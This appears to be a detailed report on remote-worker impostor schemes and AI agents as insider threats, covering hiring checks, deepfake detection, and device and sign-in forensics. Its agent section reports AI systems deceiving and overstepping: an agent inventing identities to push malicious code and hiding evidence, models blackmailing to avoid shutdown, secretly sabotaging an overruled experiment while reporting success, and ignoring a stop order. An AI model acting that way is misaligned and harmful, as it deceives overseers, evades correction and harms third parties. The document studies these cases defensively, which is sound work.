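In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, so the Mythos 5 result should not be read as a failure rate of one in five. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

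That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused the code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several GitHub accounts and submitted the code. According to The Record, it then posted endorsements from accounts it controlled and emailed the developers under invented names. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence. According to AISI, the agent also considered starting again under a new identity.

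AISI found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found that a badly configured prompt had led the agent to conclude, in a number of runs, that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside the task's scope in some runs where they had the information they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering.

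The agent in this incident was an outsider trying to win trust. It held no job and had no credentials for the project it attacked, so the incident does not show an agent infiltrating an employer. The agent was also being tested with some safeguards off, and AISI cannot yet say when it identified the people as real or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Employers would usually ask for more than a GitHub account, and an agent applying for a salaried job would probably still need a facilitator to appear on camera and receive the laptop.

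It does show that a model can invent identities and use them against a particular person simply because this might help it finish a task. The attempt failed, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Microsoft's statement that attackers were not yet using agents at scale dates from March 2026, four months before the AISI incident. Even then, the company described a North Korean group, Coral Sleet, that used agentic tools to build fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious files. In another case of deliberate misuse, described in *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper caught an AI agent sending malicious contributions to the open-source repositories of their employer, the software company Datadog.

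The March statement was about scale, so two cases do not contradict it. The AISI and Hugging Face incidents do not contradict it either, since no criminal or hostile state directed those agents. But these incidents do weaken the explanation that agents were too unreliable. By July, agents were running complicated and sometimes deceptive operations for days, so the March statement is a poor guide to what attackers could do by the end of the year.

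### What deployed agents do in simulations

Much of the evidence about agents turning against the organisations that deploy them comes from staged experiments. The best known is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, whose subtitle called language models potential "insider threats". Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional workplaces where they faced an ethical dilemma, and some blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Other fictional scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

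*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) later investigated why the Claude 4 models had behaved this way. It attributes the behavior mostly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model tended to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story would do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If that result holds more widely, an operator who gives an agent an invented human name may unintentionally weaken some of its safety training.

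Anthropic then tried to remove the behaviour through training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests of this kind. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. The score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose, both had trained on similar scenarios. They also report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. A company choosing an agent should therefore ask how it behaves in situations its developer did not train it for.

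*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a search for new failures in 2026 models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment appeared to run normally but had no effect, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked whether its summary had left out any local changes.

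Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, but in about a third of those runs they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. Open interference is much easier to deal with than sabotage, but an agent that overrides a manager's final decision is still acting outside its authority.

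In another scenario, which resembles an employee connecting an agent to their own account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company. In one run it sent misleading notices to 11 investors and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. In another it passed information from his files to a lawyer and later warned investors, although he had told it to stop. Either behaviour could harm an employer, because an agent may help a dishonest employee or may send confidential information outside the company without being told to.

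Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their figures do not predict how often agents will misbehave in real offices. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test. The experiments are more useful for showing what to check for, such as an agent reporting success but leaving out a change it made.

### How far the insider comparison holds

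The argument for treating agents as insiders is based on their access. In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer say that trusting someone means giving them access to things one values, and an organisation can do that with software as easily as with a person. They add that AI systems, like people, can be biased, mistaken or manipulated by outsiders, so they would apply the same protective principles to agents as to staff. Few real cases were public when they wrote in 2025, and their example was a robot that had "kidnapped" 12 other robots, but the incidents of 2026 have made their case considerably stronger.

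*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that has learned a subtly wrong version of its goals during training, without any outside attacker. The human equivalent is an employee who seems loyal and passes every audit but has misunderstood what the organisation wants. The survey defines the term to cover only agents that behave correctly under test, so its claim that no test before deployment can detect them is true by definition. Testers do find other badly behaved agents before deployment, as Lynch and colleagues did.

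The opposing view is that agents are software and organisations should secure them as software. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that a rogue agent is "just a program pursuing its objectives", no different in essence from a chess program that beats him. He was discussing whether agents are conscious, not how to run an insider-threat programme. But if he is right, an organisation should worry less about an agent's character and more about what it can access. AISI similarly advises that standard cyber hygiene remains the most effective response. Its own incident supports this, since a code reviewer and ordinary traffic monitoring limited the damage.

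Each view is useful for different decisions. The insider comparison works best when an organisation is deciding what an agent may access and who answers for it, because an agent with valid credentials gets past the defences that keep strangers out, just as an employee does. Much of the rest of insider-threat practice applies less well to agents.

Motive is one difficulty. Investigators of human insiders look for grievances, debts or divided loyalties, but AISI found that its agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task. The closest equivalent to a motive is therefore the agent's instructions. MJ Rathbun's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God", but contained no instruction to attack anyone. Investigators can read such a file, unlike a human mind, but the agent could also edit this one, so the version they find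 may differ from the one its operator wrote.

Deterrence hardly applies to the agent itself. Fear of dismissal or prison restrains some employees, but in the 2025 experiments the prospect of being shut down led models to blackmail. Penalties may still restrain the people who run agents, provided someone can identify them, but MJ Rathbun's operator came forward only anonymously.

Martin and Mercer think warning signs are also harder to recognise in AI than in humans, though they concede that security staff struggle to find valid ones even there. An agent may behave normally until the session in which it does harm. However, many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Before sabotaging the experiment, Gemini wrote that the key was "to intervene subtly", a kind of record that few human saboteurs leave. Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning with caution because it may not reflect why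 the model acted.

The greatest difference between agents and human insiders is that agents can be copied and reset. Testers can therefore put the same agent through the same situation 20 times, but a flaw in one copy is likely to be present in all of them. An operator can also replace the model behind a persona, as MJ Rathbun's operator did repeatedly. The persona's past good behaviour is then weak evidence of what it will do next.

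Resetting an agent does not undo what it has done. At AISI, later agents picked up the accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. An organisation that removes an agent therefore has to close its accounts and revoke its keys, as it would for a dismissed employee. It also has to look for anything the agent left that another copy could use.

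## Checking identity before and during hiring

An employer can stop an impostor most easily during hiring, before handing over a laptop or a password. The usual checks run from the application to the first day. Most of them test whether the applicant is a real person with a real history, so a paid facilitator can often pass them.

### Application data and the official red flags

The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, which agencies from 11 countries issued in July 2026, has one list of red flags for companies that run hiring and freelancing platforms and another for employers. It does not rank them, but AI now helps impostors avoid some of them much more than others:

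| | Red flags for platforms | Red flags for employers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has weakened** | Identity documents that look forged or edited; false reviews that an account posts about itself | Language errors typical of machine translation; video that looks manipulated or does not match the photo ID; refusal to join video meetings |
| **AI has changed little** | Account name differs from the name on the payment account; one identity document behind several accounts; several accounts on one IP address; one account on several IP addresses within a short time; frequent changes to contact or bank details; very long logins; implausibly high working hours | Rates below the market; signs that several people operate the account; requests for payment in cryptocurrency |

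The signs in the second row still work because most come from records rather than appearances. AI can polish a profile, but an impostor who wants five accounts and has only one stolen passport scan still has to use it five times. Seven of the nine platform flags are of this kind, compared with three of the six employer flags. Platforms can compare thousands of accounts, whereas an employer usually judges one applicant at a time. Facilitators weaken some of these signs, for instance by lending a bank account in the right name.

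Employers can improve identity checks by comparing applicants with each other and with past cases. The FBI observes that North Korean workers change bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually often because platforms keep banning them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) warn that dismissed impostors may reapply under new names, using what they learned inside to tailor their applications. A delivery address or portfolio that matches an earlier case is therefore worth a closer look. A list of banned names is much less useful, and the FBI says it can block qualified applicants and harm people whose identities the workers stole.

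Simple research on an applicant can also help. Underhill (2026), in *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies*, describes how a cybersecurity company checked a suspected operative in June 2025, apparently the applicant whom Nisos asked about an invented hurricane. The CV closely copied the job advertisement, and researchers found other CVs online under the same name with conflicting details. Copying alone proves little, since many honest applicants use AI to match a CV to an advertisement. Conflicting histories are better evidence, but people with common names need a chance to explain them.

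Nobody has a reliable figure for how many applicants are impostors, and many of the figures in circulation come from companies that sell detection tools. Halbert (2026), writing for one such company, Pindrop, reports in *The FBI's New Alert Says Your Hiring Process Is a Security Perimeter* that AI-driven attacks in Pindrop's data grew by 1,390% between the end of 2024 and early 2026. She also cites a Gartner claim that deepfakes had hit two in three organisations. Neither figure gives the share of applicants who are impostors, because the first is a growth rate without a starting level and the second counts organisations. Welling and colleagues repeat a claim that the number of infiltrated companies rose by 220% in a year, which they attribute only to "threat intelligence groups". Forecasts of the share of fake candidates are also unreliable, because they depend on knowing how many impostors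 went undetected.

### References and employment history

A reference check establishes that someone with the applicant's name held a job or earned a degree. The FBI advised employers in July 2025 to confirm both directly with the businesses and schools. Welling and colleagues add that the employer should find the contact details independently, which defeats applicants who list accomplices as former managers. This may not work against a front company that facilitators have set up with its own website and staff.

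The check also fails when an impostor uses the identity of someone with a real career. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case in Tokyo in which an applicant used AI to impersonate a real executive in an online interview with a Japanese IT company. The applicant asked for fully remote work and ended the interview on learning that the job required in-person attendance. The company later matched the CV to the real executive, and analysts found signs that the video was synthetic. A routine job requirement had ended the attempt before any forensic work began. An honest applicant who cannot travel might also have withdrawn, so withdrawal is only weak evidence of impersonation.

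Reference checks mostly take up honest applicants' time. Some former employers have closed, and a call to a current employer can reveal that the applicant is looking for work, so it is fairer to wait until after a conditional offer to make that call. Companies that hire through staffing agencies may not see any of these checks. The FBI says contract IT work is a common way for impostors to get hired, so the agency's contract should specify which checks it performs and what evidence it keeps.

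### Identity documents and assurance levels

Identity proofing means establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. The main American standard is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-63-4. It sets out proofing rules for online government services, but private organisations may use them too.

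Proofing has three steps. In resolution, the checker collects enough information to single out one real person. In validation, the checker confirms that the documents are genuine and that the details agree with authoritative records. In verification, the checker confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the documents belong. The guidelines then define three identity assurance levels (IALs), which demand increasingly strong evidence:

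| Level | Documents | Link between applicant and documents | Main threats it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item of at least "fair" strength, such as an employee card with a photograph | A code sent to a phone or postal address, or a face comparison | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities |
| IAL2 | One "superior" item, such as a passport with a readable chip; or two "strong" items; or one strong and one fair | A face comparison, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a login to a trusted digital identity | Basic forgery, stolen documents, targeted attacks |
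| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | A face or other biometric comparison at a controlled site with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric sample to keep | Advanced forgery and theft |

Employers can use these levels to find out what a vendor's "verified" badge means. At IAL2, for example, the applicant may prove ownership of an identity by returning a code sent by post. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that relatives and close associates can intercept such codes. A facilitator who lives at the address would receive the code directly.

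The guidelines also set maximum error rates. A document scanner may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Face matching may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 pairs of different people and reject at most one in 100 genuine matches. A scanner that barely met the standard could reject the documents of 100 in every 1,000 honest applicants, so Temoshok and colleagues recommend also offering a "trusted referee", a person trained to handle failed scans, recent name changes and missing papers.

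Providers may also compare an applicant's face with the faces of everyone already enrolled, to find one person using several names. This might have exposed a man whom one business hired three times under different personas. The guidelines allow no more than one false match per 1,000 searches, and a person must review any match before the provider turns the applicant away.

American employers must also complete Form I-9, which records that a new employee has shown proof of identity and the right to work. Welling and colleagues point out that a facilitator can satisfy this step remotely or in person. The FBI suggests that employers can make fraud harder by requiring a US passport, asking for several forms of identification, or using E-Verify, the government's system for checking work eligibility. Employers should take legal advice before following the first two suggestions, because Welling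 and colleagues warn against demanding particular documents, or more documents than the law requires, during the I-9 process.

Even honest applicants have reason to hesitate before sending a passport scan. NIST's list of threats includes criminals who pose as employers to collect identity documents. An employer can ease that worry by explaining how it will store the documents and by asking for them only once it is ready to make an offer, which also reduces the amount of sensitive data it holds.

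NIST's rules cover only natural persons. An autonomous agent with an invented name should therefore fail at the first step, unless a human lends it an identity.

### How liveness checks work

A liveness check tests whether the camera is showing a live person. In a presentation attack, someone tries to fool the check by holding a photograph, mask or screen up to a real camera. In an injection attack, someone replaces the camera's video with other footage before it reaches the checker. Real-time face swaps are injection attacks, and they are harder to catch because a live person controls them and can respond to instructions.

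Passive checks analyse the video for flaws, such as unnatural skin texture or poorly blended edges. Active checks require the person to follow an unpredictable instruction, such as turning their head. A recording cannot respond to the instruction, and a live face swap tends to show more visible errors when the face is at an unusual angle or partly covered. Temoshok and colleagues require remote services to check for software that imitates a camera and to analyse the video for manipulation. They also require staff who attend a remote session to ask for random movements, but say that such measures cannot address every attack.

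*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swap tools to impersonate someone else in the other 72. The researchers measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake session as more suspicious than a random genuine one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

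The detector's AUC was 87.8% while the volunteers held still and rose to 98.8% when the researchers averaged its scores over a series of requested movements. The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks but rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1%. An employer that treated such a rejection as proof of fraud would wrong many honest applicants.

In July 2025 the FBI suggested asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, because this might disrupt AI-generated video. In the experiment, covering part of the face lowered the AUC from 91.0% to 84.0% against one tool, which the researchers had set up to cope with objects in front of the face, and made no clear difference against the other. Passing the hand test therefore proves little. Head turns did better on average, but the study had only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, so it cannot establish which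 gesture works best.

### How accurately people and software spot fakes

Interviewers rarely have a liveness system and usually rely on their own eyes. Four studies measured how well people spot deepfakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) showed people short clips of public figures. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used two older collections of manipulated faces and voices. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) tested a small group. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used silent five-second clips, with fakes from seven recent video generators.

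| Study | Sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | 24 people | 80.8% overall; 73.3% on fakes |
| Chen and Goh | 195 people, 780 judgements | 76% overall; 72% on fakes, 79% on real clips |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 people, 40 clips from each collection | 63.3% on one collection, 59.5% on the other |
| Shykula and colleagues | Benchmark of 2,691 clips | 52.6% on fakes, 76.0% on real clips |

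People did worst on the newest fakes, catching only about half. They also mistook roughly a quarter of the real clips in that study for fakes. Interviewers may catch even fewer fakes, because the participants knew that some clips were fake and interviewers usually aren't warned.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Chen and Goh's participants were just as confident about fake clips as about real ones, although they judged the fakes less accurately. Hashmi and colleagues found that people overrated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Accuracy rose to about 68% after their participants learned the right answers, but they were judging the same clips a second time and called just as many real people fake as before. Such training may therefore help recruiters a little without protecting honest candidates from being mistaken for fakes.

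People did much better in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), where the average of many viewers' ratings of each video reached an AUC of 93.1%, higher than the software tested. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, so interviewers who record their impressions separately and then compare them may do better than a single recruiter.

The accuracy of detection software varies even more, mainly with how familiar the fakes are. Earlier research found detectors to be 87.5% to 97.5% accurate on one of the collections that Hashmi and colleagues used. But nine detectors had AUCs between 44.0% and 69.7% on the newer clips that Shykula and colleagues collected. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) set seven detectors to wrongly flag 5% of real videos. On average they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, while random flagging would have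 caught 5%.

Detectors can improve when developers adapt them. In *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), adapted still-image detectors reached an average AUC of 95.5% across 14 video generators. But buyers should still ask for results on current tools and at a stated false positive rate. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Compression in video calls also hides traces of forgery. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) found that heavy compression lowered detectors' video-level scores by 7.5%.

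Most of these studies used recorded clips, many of them entirely artificial. A fake candidate is more likely to be a live person with an altered face, so the experiment by Firc and colleagues is closer to a real interview.

### The interview as a conversation

In a video interview, a candidate's answers can reveal more than the picture. In the case Underhill describes, the candidate claimed more than ten years' experience but struggled with unscripted questions, and ended the call when asked to demonstrate earlier work. The FBI suggests having candidates point the camera out of a window while they answer questions about their claimed location. Another sign, according to Welling and colleagues, is that the person on camera blames technical problems and moves the detailed discussion to a phone call or chat, where someone else can answer.

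These interview methods help show whether the person on the call can discuss the work and the place they claim to live. A skilled proxy or AI that supplies answers on screen makes them less reliable. They can also be unfair to honest candidates, who may look away because they are nervous, lose their connection, or have good reason not to show strangers the view from their home. Halbert lists accents, VPNs and requests for disability accommodations among the features of honest applications that can look suspicious. Interviewers can reduce unfairness by asking every candidate for the same demonstration and offering a second call when the technology fails.

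The FBI also advises employers to capture images at the interview and compare them with later meetings. This catches cases where a different person appears after the interview, but not cases where a hired caller attends both the interview and the meetings.

### Delivery of equipment and the first day

Delivering a laptop tests whether the new employee can receive a parcel at the address they gave. The FBI recommends sending equipment only to the address on the employee's identity documents, and asking for further proof if they request a different address. Welling and colleagues suggest that the carrier check photo identification, or that the employee collect the laptop from a coworker. A late change of address can be a warning sign, but people also move house, stay with family or avoid putting a home address on file for their own safety.

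A facilitator who lends both an identity and an address will pass the delivery check. In-person collection is a stronger check because a colleague can compare whoever collects the laptop with the interview images, but it can't show where the laptop goes next.

On the first day, the employer can link the earlier checks to the new account, using NIST's IAL3 as a model. The checker keeps a biometric sample from the proofing session and, if the login device is issued later, compares the recipient with that sample before activating the device. This prevents one person from passing the identity check and another from collecting the credentials. The FBI advises giving no access to any system until the background check is complete, which may leave an honest recruit waiting for a slow school or court to reply. Employers can use that time for paid training that needs no internal access.

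### Proving who exists and proving who works

A facilitator can pass identity checks under their own name, because their passport is genuine, their face matches it, and they live at the address on the form. They can even give fingerprints or meet a client in person. The checks identify the facilitator correctly, but the employer wrongly assumes that this person will do the job.

More accurate document scanners and face matching cannot solve this problem. The employer needs evidence that connects the enrolled person to the work, and the available remedies do this to different degrees:

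| Remedy | What it adds | What can still defeat it | Cost to honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day in person | Shows that the documented person exists and matches the interview images | A facilitator who attends, then hands over the work | Travel, which is hardest for carers and some disabled people |
| Repeated face or fingerprint checks | Show that the enrolled person is present at those moments | A facilitator who stays near the laptop | Biometric storage, interruptions and false rejections |
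| Unscheduled video conversations about recent work | Test whether the enrolled person understands what they delivered | A well-briefed facilitator, or answers from AI | Stress, especially for people working in a second language |
| Regular work in person | Lets colleagues watch the person do the job | Work secretly delegated outside those hours | The loss of fully remote work |

An in-person first day probably deters an impostor who has a stolen identity but no one to attend under that name. The Tokyo applicant left as soon as attendance was mentioned. An impostor with a willing facilitator can get through it by having the facilitator travel in and work for one day.

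Repeated checks make the arrangement harder to sustain because the facilitator has to remain available. An unexpected face check on the laptop may expose a facilitator who lives far from it, but one who keeps it at home can look into its camera for every check. Halbert describes a case in which Pindrop noticed synthetic video in one interview and a false location in another, and saw the full pattern only by comparing the two. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it illustrates why the results of all checks should be kept in one record.

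The easiest way to test whether the enrolled person is doing the work is to ask them, live and without notice, to explain or change a recent piece of it. This would be difficult for someone like Jasmine, the caller with no technical skills, unless a developer fed her the answers. It won't catch a capable facilitator who understands the work but did not do it. Support for this check comes from reasoning and individual incidents rather than trials, so a poor answer should lead to further checks, not dismissal.

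These remedies cost more than a document scan, and an employer need not apply all of them to every job. An in-person first day and later conversations about the work make the most sense for roles with access to source code, money or personal data. Everyone in such a role should face the same checks, partly because discrimination law limits how far an employer can single people out.

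## Reading device, network and account records after hiring

A facilitator can pass every identity check and then let somebody else do the job. The employer's records can sometimes expose this because they show how and from where the new employee's laptop and account are being used. Most employers already keep such records for purposes such as repairing computers, keeping intruders out and paying salaries.

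| Record | What it holds | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Device management | Who has which laptop, its settings and when it last checked in | A laptop that never reported in, or that lacks the company's security software |
| Installed software | Programs and browser extensions | Remote desktop or screen-streaming tools |
| Hardware history | USB devices, monitors and sound devices, with dates | Remote-control hardware, video capture devices |
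| Sign-in logs | Time, internet address, approximate location and the device that confirmed the login | Anonymising services, foreign locations, one phone confirming several people's logins |
| Network history | Wi-Fi networks and routers the laptop has used | A laptop that moved on after delivery, or that shares a home with a colleague's |
| Payroll | Bank details, postal address and every change to them | Payment to someone else, unusually frequent changes |

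An employer can collect all of this without reading messages or watching screens, though some of the investigations described below went further.

### The signs in the FBI's announcement

Each behaviour that the FBI listed in October 2026 solves a practical problem for an impostor. Honest employees sometimes have the same problem.

Remote desktop software lets an operative abroad see and control a laptop in a facilitator's home. Besides AnyDesk and TeamViewer, the FBI names RustDesk, Chrome Remote Desktop, Splashtop Streamer and the remote management software that IT departments use to look after many computers at once. An honest employee may also use remote desktop software to get technical support or to reach the work laptop from another room.

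Timing helps to separate these cases. Microsoft's June 2025 guidance, *Jasper Sleet*, describes workers who download remote management software as soon as the laptop arrives and use it with a VPN (a virtual private network, which hides the user's real internet address behind another). Few new hires need to do that in their first hours. A company that approves one remote tool and bans the rest can also ask about any other tool as a breach of policy, without accusing anyone of fraud.

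Remote-control hardware does the same job without any software on the laptop. The device plugs into the USB port, where it appears as a keyboard and mouse, and into the video output, where it appears as a monitor. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a list of installed programs will therefore miss it. Microsoft's *Imposter for hire* describes a company where investigators found four accounts connecting PiKVM devices, a common make, to employer-issued workstations, and says the devices bypassed traditional security software. However, the laptop has to recognise the new keyboard and monitor, and it usually records their names.

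In *Detecting IP KVMs*, Ullrich (2026) tested two of these devices. The NanoKVM appeared under its own name in the USB records. The PiKVM had a generic USB name but appeared as "PiKVM V3" in the data that a monitor sends to a computer. Ullrich knew of no security product that checked the monitor data. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends checking both sources and adjusting the list of vendor names and serial numbers over time (*Detect Remote Access via USB Hardware (TinyPilot, PiKVM)*, 2025). Owners can change the names, so a clean record doesn't rule out such a device.

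These devices are also common legitimate tools that a company's own policy may allow, according to MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025). Administrators use them to restart and repair distant machines. Hobbyists can afford them too, since the SANS Internet Storm Center puts the price of an assembled PiKVM at around $300. Ullrich notes that office staff could also attach one to a desk computer and secretly work from home, which is a lesser offence. An investigator should therefore ask what the person's job is and which machine the device was attached to, because a PiKVM on a test server is unremarkable, while a salesperson has little reason to attach one to a work laptop.

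The FBI also lists GL.iNet as a brand of remote-control hardware. The company makes travel routers too, which people carry to get a private network in a hotel, so the brand name alone is weak evidence of remote control.

Unrelated downloads are harder to interpret. The FBI names OBS Studio, a free program for recording and broadcasting video, which impostor workers combine with the service VDO.Ninja to set up remote connections. It also names Homebrew, which installs other programs on a Mac. Many people use OBS Studio to record training videos, and so many programmers use Homebrew that finding it on a developer's laptop is almost no evidence of an impostor. The FBI describes software unconnected to the person's role, so the fair comparison is with colleagues who do the same job.

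Searching the employer's laptop for recording software will usually miss the daily screen recordings that supervisors demand. The FBI explains that the workers record on their own devices, which may be several connections away from the laptop.

Frequent changes of bank account or address can be innocent, because employees switch banks, move house or leave a partner. A payee whose name differs from the employee's is a more useful sign than the number of changes, although joint accounts and married names explain some mismatches. Outside thieves may also have changed the bank details. Microsoft describes a group it calls Storm-2657 that attacked user accounts at companies using Workday, a human resources system. When bank details change unexpectedly, payroll staff should rule out a stolen user account before suspecting the employee.

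### Sign-in times and places

The best-known location alert is "impossible travel", which appears when one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Microsoft uses these alerts as one weak signal in a machine-learning system that picks out suspect accounts, most often where sign-ins alternate between a Western country and China or Russia. Its analysts review each account before they warn the customer.

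According to Microsoft's *Anomaly detection policies in Defender for Cloud Apps*, an older guide, two sign-ins from the same country or from neighbouring countries do not trigger the alert. An operative abroad who always signs in through a remotely controlled laptop in Texas would therefore never trigger it. The alert tends to catch workers who make mistakes, such as opening their email directly from abroad.

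It also flags honest people whose VPN or phone network makes them appear to be elsewhere. In an older post, Microsoft says it cut false positives by almost 75% by ignoring failed logins, discounting VPN traffic and making other changes. But an alert that discounts VPN traffic may also overlook an impostor who uses a VPN, so employers who adopt such a filter need a separate check for the VPN services that impostors favour.

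One of those services is Astrill, a commercial VPN. Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025), in *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign*, found accounts whose sign-ins first came from American or other Western addresses and later from Russian, Chinese or other Asian ones, often through Astrill. They also found one device completing the second login step (such as approving a prompt on a phone) for several employees' accounts at the same company. The sessions shared identifiers, an internet provider and a location. A device shared this way is a strong sign because colleagues rarely approve each other's logins. Administrators who have both an ordinary and a privileged account often approve both on one phone, so an employer should count how many people, rather than how many accounts, use each device to approve logins.

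Two employees' laptops on the same home connection can also point to a laptop farm, but this sign is becoming less useful as farms get smaller. The Record reports that searches in October 2024 found more than 70 laptops and remote access devices at eight locations, or about nine at each. Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025) reports about 137 laptops at 21 sites in June 2025, or between six and seven at each. The 2026 Texas raids that Greig covered found fewer than five at each. A farm holds laptops from several employers, so each employer may now see only one of its own machines there. The sign can also be a false alarm, because couples and flatmates who work for the same company share a connection, and some internet providers put many households behind one address.

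Working hours are even weaker evidence. Microsoft suggests looking for activity that doesn't match co-workers' hours, and the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* adds that different people may use the same account at different times of day. But parents, carers and people with colleagues overseas also keep odd hours, and an impostor can work the employer's normal hours.

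### How Huntress reached its conclusions

Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* is the most detailed public account of such records in use. In 2026 Huntress, a security company that monitors devices and accounts for other businesses, helped investigate five people it considers likely North Korean workers, three in healthcare and two in financial services.

The healthcare investigation began in February, when an Australian client suspected that three employees were North Koreans posing as Chinese. Their accounts kept signing in through Astrill, a commercial VPN. This justified looking further but was weak evidence, especially since many people in China use such VPNs to reach blocked websites.

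Huntress then examined six months of the client's Microsoft 365 logs. All three accounts had also used IPRoyal, which sells access to other internet addresses, and WorkTitans, a "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning one that tolerates abusive customers. An honest employee might well have one VPN, but three colleagues are much less likely to choose the same three services independently.

The working hours were weaker evidence. Less than half of each account's activity fell within expected business hours, but Huntress gives no figure for the client's other staff, so it is hard to tell how unusual that was. Activity peaked at exactly midnight UTC, which is 9am in North Korea. That is also 8am in China and mid-morning in eastern Australia, so the same peak would be expected if the workers were who they claimed to be. Scheduled tasks can also produce a peak on the hour.

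At this point the client had good grounds for suspicion, but no proof that anyone's identity was false until Huntress found photographs of identity documents in the online storage of two of the workers. The two passports were issued in the same city, one day apart. The two identity cards had the same validity dates and issuing police station, and the addresses were on the same street. All the pictures were taken with the same model of phone, its clock set to a time zone five hours behind China's, and the two passport photographs were taken eight minutes apart.

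Most of those overlaps could be innocent, since two friends who moved to a city together might renew their papers at the same office and photograph them on one phone. But friendship does not explain why the backs of the two identity cards showed the same physical damage. Both workers had apparently submitted a picture of the same card. Nor does it explain why their electricity bills contained the same garbled words, including "dlutter" for "clutter", and links to a power company in Arizona.

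The documents are strong evidence that these two identities were false, but much weaker evidence that the workers were North Korean. That conclusion rests mainly on the anonymising services and the hours. Huntress reports no matching documents for the third worker, whose case depends more on the similarity of the logs. An employer can act on a false identity without settling the worker's nationality, but nationality matters if the employer has to report a possible sanctions breach.

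The employer could have found the matching documents much earlier. The workers had apparently used them during onboarding, so human resources could have compared the two sets of copies without searching anyone's files.

The first financial services case, in August, started with a warning from another security company. The suspect had only just joined, and the laptop did not yet have Huntress's monitoring software. Windows had kept its own records, however, and investigators used them to reconstruct the laptop's first two weeks:

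| Date and time (UTC) | What the records contained | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Connection to the IT provider's guest Wi-Fi | The provider was setting up the laptop |
| 27 July | First sign-ins to the company's online services | The laptop may have reached its delivery address |
| 31 July, 04:16 | Connection to a travel router | Someone may have been moving the laptop again |
| 31 July, 16:51 | Connection to a home router | The laptop had reached a private house |
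| 31 July, 21:12 | A PiKVM attached | Someone could now control it over the internet |
| 31 July, 21:26 | A wired connection, and no Wi-Fi afterwards | The laptop had a fixed place, possibly in a laptop farm |
| 4 August | A video capture device that registers as a webcam | Video from another source could appear in meetings as the worker's camera |

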